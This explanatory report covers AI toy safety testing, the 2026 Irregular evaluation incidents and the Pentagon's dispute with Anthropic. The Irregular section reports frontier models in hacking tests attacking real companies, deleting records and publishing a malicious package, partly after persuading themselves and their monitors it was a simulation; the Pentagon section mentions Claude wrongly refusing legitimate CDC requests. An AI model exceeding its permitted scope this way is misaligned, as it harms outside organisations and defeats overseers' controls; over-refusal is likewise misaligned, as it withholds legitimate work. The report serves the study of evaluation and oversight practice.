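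A safety filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect harm that depends on the earlier conversation, however accurate it is on the categories it was built for. If a toy tells a child "You can always talk to me instead", the filter will find no violence or sexual content. The reply may be kind, or it may push the child away from their parents, depending on what was said in the preceding half-hour.

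Teenagers are also much older than the children who play with Kumma. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) is closer to the toy market. It tests chat models rather than filters, using realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11 in ten categories of risk and in several languages and cultural settings. Follow-up questions check whether the model keeps to its limits over several turns. Some versions of a question state the child's age, some only imply that a child is asking, and some give no clue. A toy maker could compare the answers to find out how much its model's caution depends on keeping track of the user's age, which Cross says the panda and the bunny failed to do.

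Stricter filters also have drawbacks. A child who wants to tell a toy that somebody is hurting her may use words that trigger the filter, and a flat refusal could discourage her from telling anyone. *CR4T* (2026) makes this argument about adolescents and proposes rewriting an unsafe reply instead of refusing to answer. A toy's rewritten reply could encourage the child to talk to an adult she trusts.

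### When the model and the filter miss the same things

Suppose a toy's model gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 turns, and the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful replies. The rate at which harmful replies reach the child is:

1/1,000 × 0.05 = 1/20,000

This is correct only if the filter misses 5 per cent of the harmful replies that this model gives. A vendor's figure may come from tests on a general collection of harmful text, most of it obviously harmful. The model's training already prevents many replies of that kind, so the harmful replies it still gives are likely to be harder for the filter to recognise.

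Take 100 harmful replies from the model, and suppose that 40 of them would be unacceptable in any product. The other 60 are harmful only because the listener is a small child. The filter misses 2 of the 40, in line with the vendor's 5 per cent, but it misses 58 of the 60 because nobody built it to find them. Overall it misses 60 per cent:

1/1,000 × 0.60 = about 1/1,700

The true rate is then twelve times the one the maker calculated. These numbers are invented, but they show how a filter can match its advertised accuracy and still do badly in a toy. The table compares the results, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate:

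| | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 60% | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that reach the child | 1 in 20,000 turns | 1 in 1,700 turns | 1 in 1,000 turns |
| Expected failures in a test of 10,000 turns | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that the test finds none | 61% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |
| Failures a day across 10,000 toys, at 100 turns each | 50 | 600 | 1,000 |

With the better filter, the finished toy will more likely than not pass a test of 10,000 turns without a failure, even though its model produces about ten harmful replies during the test. A model that produced six times as many would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing. The filter hides the model's faults until the maker switches to a faster filter or the filtering service fails, much as the Therac-20's circuits hid its software error.

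Testing the finished toy would almost certainly reveal a problem in the 60 per cent case, provided the test included the questions small children ask. But it would not show whether the toy needed a better filter or a better model, because a model that fails in 12 of 1,000 turns, behind a filter that misses 5 per cent of those failures, would also produce about six failures in 10,000 turns.

### Testing the layers alone and together

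To tell a good filter from one that shares most of the model's blind spots, the toy maker can run 10,000 turns of conversation with the filter off and have people review the replies for harm. If they find about ten harmful replies, the maker can then run those through the filter. A filter that misses 5 per cent of harmful replies would let three or more of the ten through only about 1 per cent of the time, while one that misses 60 per cent would do so about 99 per cent of the time. Ten replies are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but they are enough to distinguish between these two filters.

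The maker may need its supplier's help to run the test, since some hosts don't let ordinary customers switch off the built-in filter. In that case, the contract could require the supplier to run it and hand over the results. The maker can also log what its own filter blocks, but someone has to review the log. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless replies, 10,000 turns will produce about 100 false alarms and only nine or ten correct blocks.

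Some faults arise only in the assembled toy, so testing each layer alone is not enough. Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes mistook "Hey Miko" for "CS GO", the abbreviation of a violent video game, and the toy began talking about the game to a user whose age was recorded as five. Typing test questions straight into the model would not have revealed this error.

Test conversations also have to be long enough. At four turns a minute, the Alilo bunny's safeguards would begin to weaken after about 80 turns, so 1,000 chats of ten turns each would miss the problem. The maker could instead use the same 10,000 turns for 50 conversations of 50 minutes each. These count as 50 trials rather than 10,000, because one bad turn makes the next more likely. If all 50 go well, the maker can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 6 per cent of such conversations go wrong. For a toy with a long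 memory, some tests also have to resume old conversations.

PIRG found Kumma's worst fault by talking to the bear for up to an hour, so no such programme was needed to find it. FoloToy could have run the same test before selling the bear, and OpenAI could have asked for the results before letting FoloToy use its model in a toy.

### What small makers can reasonably do

Small makers have a good reply to some of this criticism. Safety layers reduce harm even when they share blind spots. The filter in the example still stops 40 per cent of harmful replies, and a better one stops 95 per cent. Most toy start-ups are too small to train their own large language model, and one they did train might well be less safe than GPT-4o. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews (2026), even Cross considers guardrail failures like Kumma's fixable, and the bear's later results support her view.

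But a small maker can limit what the toy does without building a model. It could end each chat after ten minutes and clear the memory, which would have kept the bunny and the panda within the period when their safeguards held. For the youngest children it could also go back to prewritten replies, like those that Tessa's designers chose. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold in 2015, had thousands of them. (Mattel withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy, which prewritten replies do nothing to prevent.)

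Much of the testing would also cost less if model suppliers did it. A supplier could test its model on young children's questions once and share the results with every toy maker that uses the model. PIRG found 20 toys on sale online that used OpenAI's technology, according to The Defender's *'Not for Kids'*. Google is stricter and forbids developers to use Gemini in products for under-18s, but PIRG found toys that used it. A supplier that relies on such a rule has to check who its customers are and what they make.

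### California's ban and the retailers' response

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a "companion chatbot" and are meant for children under 16. The ban lasts until January 2031, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026). As National Law Review points out, a maker can't avoid it by adding filters, parental controls or time limits, or by testing the toy.

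The ban applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, so it would cover such a toy even if its filter blocked every harmful answer. PIRG has a similar concern because Miko 3 sometimes discouraged testers from leaving in 2025, although Cross says the company has since corrected this. A toy that only answers questions and remembers nothing might fall outside the ban, depending on how courts read the definition.

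A related law, Senate Bill 1119, is closer to product testing. It requires companies that run companion chatbots for children to assess the risks every year, and introduces independent child-safety audits from 2029. Auditors will learn much more if they can see the filter's logs and test the model without the filter than if they can only talk to the finished product.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's acted sooner, removing online listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys likely to be used by under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three but listed with an age setting of 16 to 18.

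*Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon began withdrawing many AI toys in early December and introducing safety checks for new ones. Amazon can check how a finished toy behaves by buying one and talking to it for an hour. It will have to ask the maker for the model's failure rate without the safety filter, and some makers will have to ask their suppliers.

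## Irregular and four AI developers, 2026: a testing contractor's open internet connection

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests ran in simulated networks built by Irregular, a security company that AI developers pay to test models before release. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first cases to become public.

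The AI developer was the customer in this case, not the supplier as it is when a toy maker or a hospital buys a model. Anthropic provided the model and the prompt, Irregular provided the network, and both companies misunderstood how these parts worked together.

### Why developers hire outsiders and remove the safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much the model could help a criminal attack computers. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges and has added others as its models have improved. It also hires outside firms because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and can assess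 its models independently.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs thousands of simulations or more across several models before a release, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model has to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a database.

The models take these tests without some of the protections in the released product. Anthropic normally adds safety filters that block attempted cyberattacks. A criminal might get around those filters, so testers have to switch them off to measure the model itself. OpenAI (2026) gives a similar reason for lowering safeguards in outside tests. Anthropic's models kept their safety training, but a capture-the-flag exercise requires them to attack something.

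With the filters off, the sealed network was the main protection for everyone outside it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this one layer.

### What the models did

Anthropic told the model in its prompts that there was no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. Irregular says the instructions for its malicious-employee scenario gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. No instruction limited the model to those addresses.

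| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's database |
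| Anthropic's internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| An OpenAI model | Broke into a website that shared the fictional target's name |
| A Meta model | Broke into an outside company's systems |
| Google's Gemini | Got into three companies' systems, one of which shared the fictional target's name |

By the developers' accounts, the models exploited basic weaknesses. They did not have to break out of the test environment because the internet connection was already open.

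The shared name was a separate mistake. Irregular had chosen its fictional company's name after a background check that missed a real website with the same name. A model searching the open internet for its target would therefore find a plausible match.

Some exercises also had a fault that led models to look beyond their simulated targets. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its target before it found the real company, and the research model began searching elsewhere when it could not reach its target at all. Anthropic has since warned testers that models often look for other ways to finish a task when a target is offline. Engineers can check for this fault before a test by confirming that the exercise can be solved.

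### How the open connection went unnoticed

Anthropic at first dated the earliest incident to April 2026, but in a fuller assessment on 9 September it reported the Opus 4.6 case, which had happened in January. The connection had therefore been open, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed.

The prompt helped hide the open connection by telling the model it had no internet access. Testers often put realistic details into simulations, so a model told this can mistake a real website for an imitation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When real security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

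Anthropic's July report covered three victim organisations. The two that Anthropic had been able to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

Neither company had properly checked the network's routes to the internet before the tests. An engineer could have found the fault in a minute by trying to open a public website from a test machine. No one watched the logs closely enough during the tests either. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

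Irregular argues that such monitoring is hard because models in a hacking test are always attacking things, which constantly sets off ordinary security software. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It is hard to spot an illegitimate attack among legitimate ones, but these tests didn't require anyone to do that. If a network is supposed to be sealed except for its link to the model, any other outgoing connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it. Irregular's argument is stronger for tests that deliberately allow some internet access.

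Even a low incident rate makes an incident likely over many simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a contractor that ran 5,000 simulations for each new model would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident with any given model, and a chance of over 99 per cent across ten models.

### What reading a sample of transcripts would have found

In July, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 that it reviewed. If someone had read 1,000 of those transcripts at random, the chance of missing all six would have been about:

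(1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 = 0.96

That leaves a 4 per cent chance of including even one. Larger samples do better, but slowly:

| Transcripts read at random | Chance of including at least one affected run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 15,400 | 50% |
| 55,400 | 95% |

At an hour per transcript, reading 55,400 transcripts would take one person about 30 years. The reader would also have to recognise the problem, which usually started late in the affected runs. Those runs contained between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

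Software can search every transcript it is given, but it will miss incidents in any that are left out. Anthropic delegated its July search to an AI agent, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling records for a review by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, before that review had properly begun. They included the January incident, which was not among the 141,006 transcripts and so could not have appeared in any sample of them.

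Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Claude's review of its own transcripts may not be fully reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitors also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events can repeat the model's mistakes. But the large search found all four known cases, and Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably.

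### Anthropic's change of mind

In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular, but it did not clear Irregular of fault. Anthropic also judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It reasoned that its models had received false information and had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it.

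In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context.

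The research model had seemed to behave best because it stopped after identifying its target as real. In most of the reruns, however, it kept attacking, so the earlier stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearly stating the permitted targets would have helped.

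Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. These rates may not carry over to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

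Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the network had been sealed. But an open connection does no harm if the model ignores it or stops in time, and Irregular says that the vast majority of runs in its malicious-employee scenario stayed inside the simulation. A sealed network would also have hidden how recklessly Mythos 5 could act, and as long as the models behaved well, nobody had a reason to check whether the network was sealed.

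Google has taken a more relaxed view of its own case. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had stopped in all three instances, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google therefore did not class the behaviour as misalignment. Stopping was better than carrying on, but Gemini had already got into three companies' systems. Anthropic had expressed some optimism in its July report because the research model stopped, but its reruns show that one good outcome proves little.

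### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its account on 14 August. The company says that all the developers' disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, and that they are "not materially separate incidents". It attributes the matching company name to human error. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a simulation without it may understate what a model can do.

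The claim that there was one issue is reasonable if it means the open connection, which all the cases shared. The claim that everything came from one scenario is harder to accept, because Anthropic says its three July incidents involved three different scenarios, only one of which depended on a matching name. Irregular mainly discusses that one and says little about the malicious package, which Anthropic considers the most worrying case.

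Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. He also found that Irregular's account gives three explanations for the matching name: an employee's oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching name after a test is built. The difference matters because Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names mainly addresses the last. The account does not give the incidents' dates or total number, or name the people responsible for the repairs. Woodward said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

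Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, was puzzled by Irregular's remarks about the difficulty of monitoring, because monitoring is essentially what Irregular does for its clients. Some of the criticism goes too far. The Record reports that Irregular did not say whether the affected outsiders had been told, but Irregular's website says the company made sure they were.

Irregular's argument for internet access is worth considering, but it doesn't excuse these incidents, because both Anthropic and OpenAI say the tests were meant to be sealed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests models before release, provides a better case for judging the argument because it had deliberately turned on internet access.

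According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol model also exceeded the scope in the same series of tests, adds that AISI had not told the models how they could and could not use the internet. So providing internet access deliberately did not ensure that the models stayed within scope. However, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the fault at Irregular had lasted for months.

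AISI no longer provides internet access by default. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers still allow it in some tests, if the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds the test's limits. This is fairly close to what Irregular calls controlled access. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can control such access well enough.

### Who told whom, and when

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The news then spread in stages:

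| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes a statement |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that its model was involved in an incident |
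| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini was involved |

Irregular privately notified OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, and says it told all the relevant developers in late July. But the first warning came from Anthropic, a customer, even though Irregular ran the machines. If Anthropic had not decided to search its old transcripts, the other three developers might have kept testing in the same environment.

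Public disclosure took much longer. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Google already knew by then, according to Irregular's later account. Irregular says it timed its August report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", though elsewhere in the report it says "some of the relevant parties". The report came out five weeks before Google's confirmation.

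ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google did notify the authorities and make sure the three companies knew. Those were the most urgent steps, but they did not help other developers and testers who might have had the same fault.

A contractor may well owe its customers confidentiality about what their models did, but it can still describe a fault in its own machines. Irregular could have said in August how many runs and how many customers were affected without naming anyone. Customers could also agree in advance to a contract term that requires the contractor to tell every user of a shared environment about a fault within, say, two days, and allows it to publish those numbers.

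Even a prompt and honest disclosure may be incomplete. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had got into a database containing several hundred rows, but it did not mention until September that the model had deleted records. It had also counted three incidents when there were four. Anthropic was probably still right to publish a week after starting its review, since OpenAI's and Meta's statements followed within days.

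### One contractor, four customers

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the four developers shared a contractor with one badly configured environment, the episode shows a problem with managing suppliers rather than what the models can do. This corrects the impression of four separate breakouts, but Anthropic's September findings suggest that supplier management is only part of the explanation. The shared environment explains why the four developers' models could reach the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept going when it had good evidence that the internet was real.

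Sharing a contractor isn't always riskier, because it lowers the chance that at least one developer is affected, though it raises the chance that all of them are. Suppose each contractor's environment independently has a 5 per cent chance of a fault like this one. If four developers use four different contractors, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one developer is affected and a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they all use the same environment, both chances are 5 per cent.

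A shared contractor also lets each customer benefit when another finds a problem. If anyone had noticed the January incident and traced it to the open connection, Irregular could have closed the connection for all four developers before the incidents of April and May. Only the contractor is in a position to notice a pattern across all its customers if each of them sees only its own transcripts.

A different kind of shared fault could be harder to detect. If a mistake in one of Irregular's exercises made it score a dangerous skill too low, four developers might release models with weaker safeguards than the models needed. No outside company would expose the mistake by finding an intruder in its systems, and the four results would seem to confirm one another. A developer can guard against this by having a second contractor, with its own exercises and machines, repeat some of the tests.

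### What changed, and what an outsider can check

| Party | What it changed or promised | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live blocking of attempts to leave a test, rules for outside testers, new tests before release | The wording of the rules and the published Mythos 5 transcript |
| OpenAI | A review of how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and incident notification with testers | Only that it promised a review |
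| Google | Worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing | Nothing specific |
| Irregular | Disabled the affected evaluation, expanded human review, set up a team to challenge its assumptions, promised clearer records of each test's set-up | The white paper on good practice, once it is published |

In its reported comments, Meta stressed that its model did not escape a secure environment or carry out an advanced attack, but said little about what it has changed.

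Anthropic's rules for testers are the most specific of these measures. A test environment should have no internet access by default and no outside connection except to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also instruct the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and should confirm that the exercise has a solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end any run that goes beyond it.

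The rules also change how prompts describe the limits. A tester should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the statement would be false and could lead a model to conclude that whatever it has reached must be simulated.

Only Anthropic and its testers can tell whether people follow these public rules. To help others check, the contractor's software could try to reach several public websites from every test machine before each evaluation and save the dated results. The developer would receive this log with the test report, and an auditor could later compare it with the list of evaluations. A single successful connection in such a test would have exposed the fault in January.

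METR's review should give outsiders a better view of Anthropic's side of the incidents. Under the agreement announced in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in early October that the investigation was still under way.

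METR wants outside experts who conduct independent root-cause investigations to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models. However, it can't always publish everything in full. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, in a separate report on how fast Anthropic is developing its models, METR said the company's redactions had limited the detail it could give.

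Anthropic's summary of the agreement mentions Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but not Irregular's machines or staff. METR may therefore be able to explain why Claude kept going, but have to rely on Irregular's account of how the connection came to be open.

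## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: who sets the terms of use

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

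The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what the two sides said to each other. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Much of the order's technical detail comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut that evidence and relied on part of it.

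### How Claude reached the military

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Other defence contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. Anthropic's role was to supply the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it for use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks.

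In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across its work. By then Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting.

The partners had accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. Unlike OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses of the downloadable Whisper, the limits were binding terms, but Anthropic had to trust its partners and the department to observe them.

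### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

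Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

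Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

### Reliability and values

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly an engineering one. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told the department that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

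A model can be good enough to advise a person but not good enough to act alone. Suppose a model misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000, and a trained observer catches nine of every ten mistakes. In 10,000 identifications, the model makes about ten mistakes, of which about one goes uncaught with the observer and all ten without. These numbers are invented, and a real observer may do much worse, as Uber's did in Tempe. But a better model could in principle overcome this objection.

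A more accurate model would not meet Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance, which is that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Greater accuracy would make that problem worse. Anthropic was open about this objection and told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The company also raised a reliability problem, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

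The department held that the law already sets the limits on military action and that a supplier should not add to them. Amodei agreed that the department "makes military decisions", so the disagreement was over whether limiting a product's use amounts to making such a decision. It hardly does when the buyer can easily choose another product, but a limit can restrict an operation once the military has built a model into its systems and made plans that depend on it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department, makes roughly this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), where he says that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a "mission-critical" product creates operational uncertainty.

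Anthropic knew how it had trained and tested Claude, and the department knew its own weapons, data and operating conditions, but neither had all the information needed to judge Claude's fitness. Lin's account of the facts gives no error rates for either excluded use, so outsiders can't tell who was right about reliability. The parties could have agreed to lift the weapons exclusion for a named system once a model passed a test they had designed together, but such a test could not have settled the argument over surveillance.

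Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying at a hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both judges, who later ruled for the department, took this as a reason to let it treat Claude as a risk. It is also a good reason not to let Claude control a weapon, which was Anthropic's position. It isn't a reason to prefer another supplier, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

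### Whether a supplier could interfere

The department's official case against Anthropic rests on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To change how Claude behaved there, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the department would test that model before using it. Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

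The concern about new versions is harder to dismiss, because training can make a model refuse requests that its buyer considers legitimate. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. But in a weapon or a hospital, a refusal can do just as much harm when no malice is involved.

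A buyer can test for refusals, though rare ones take many tests to find. If a new version wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 requests of a particular kind, testing 300 such requests gives a 26 per cent chance of finding a refusal, and testing about 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance. If somebody had deliberately tied the refusal to an unusual phrase, even 3,000 ordinary requests would probably miss it. Lin pointed out that many defence software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. The department's best protection against any of them is to keep the version it has tested until it has a good reason to change, which is easier when the supplier can't reach the running copy.

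Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, and described the proposed calls as an offer to allow exceptions. But if Michael's account is right, his practical objection was strong, because a defence system with minutes to respond can't wait for a supplier's approval. The two sides would have needed to agree on such exceptions in advance for each system.

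### One dispute, two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
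| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Rao applied the broader wording of the 2018 law. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. Katsas wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

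The courts also disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The majority in Washington found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

The timing supported Lin. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he feared sabotage from a company he was about to sign a deal with. The email fits better with the majority's view that the department mainly wanted its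 clause, although Lin took it as further evidence of retaliation.

The Washington ruling could matter to many other suppliers, because AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They said no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation.

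For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin struck down Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government had already appealed her preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

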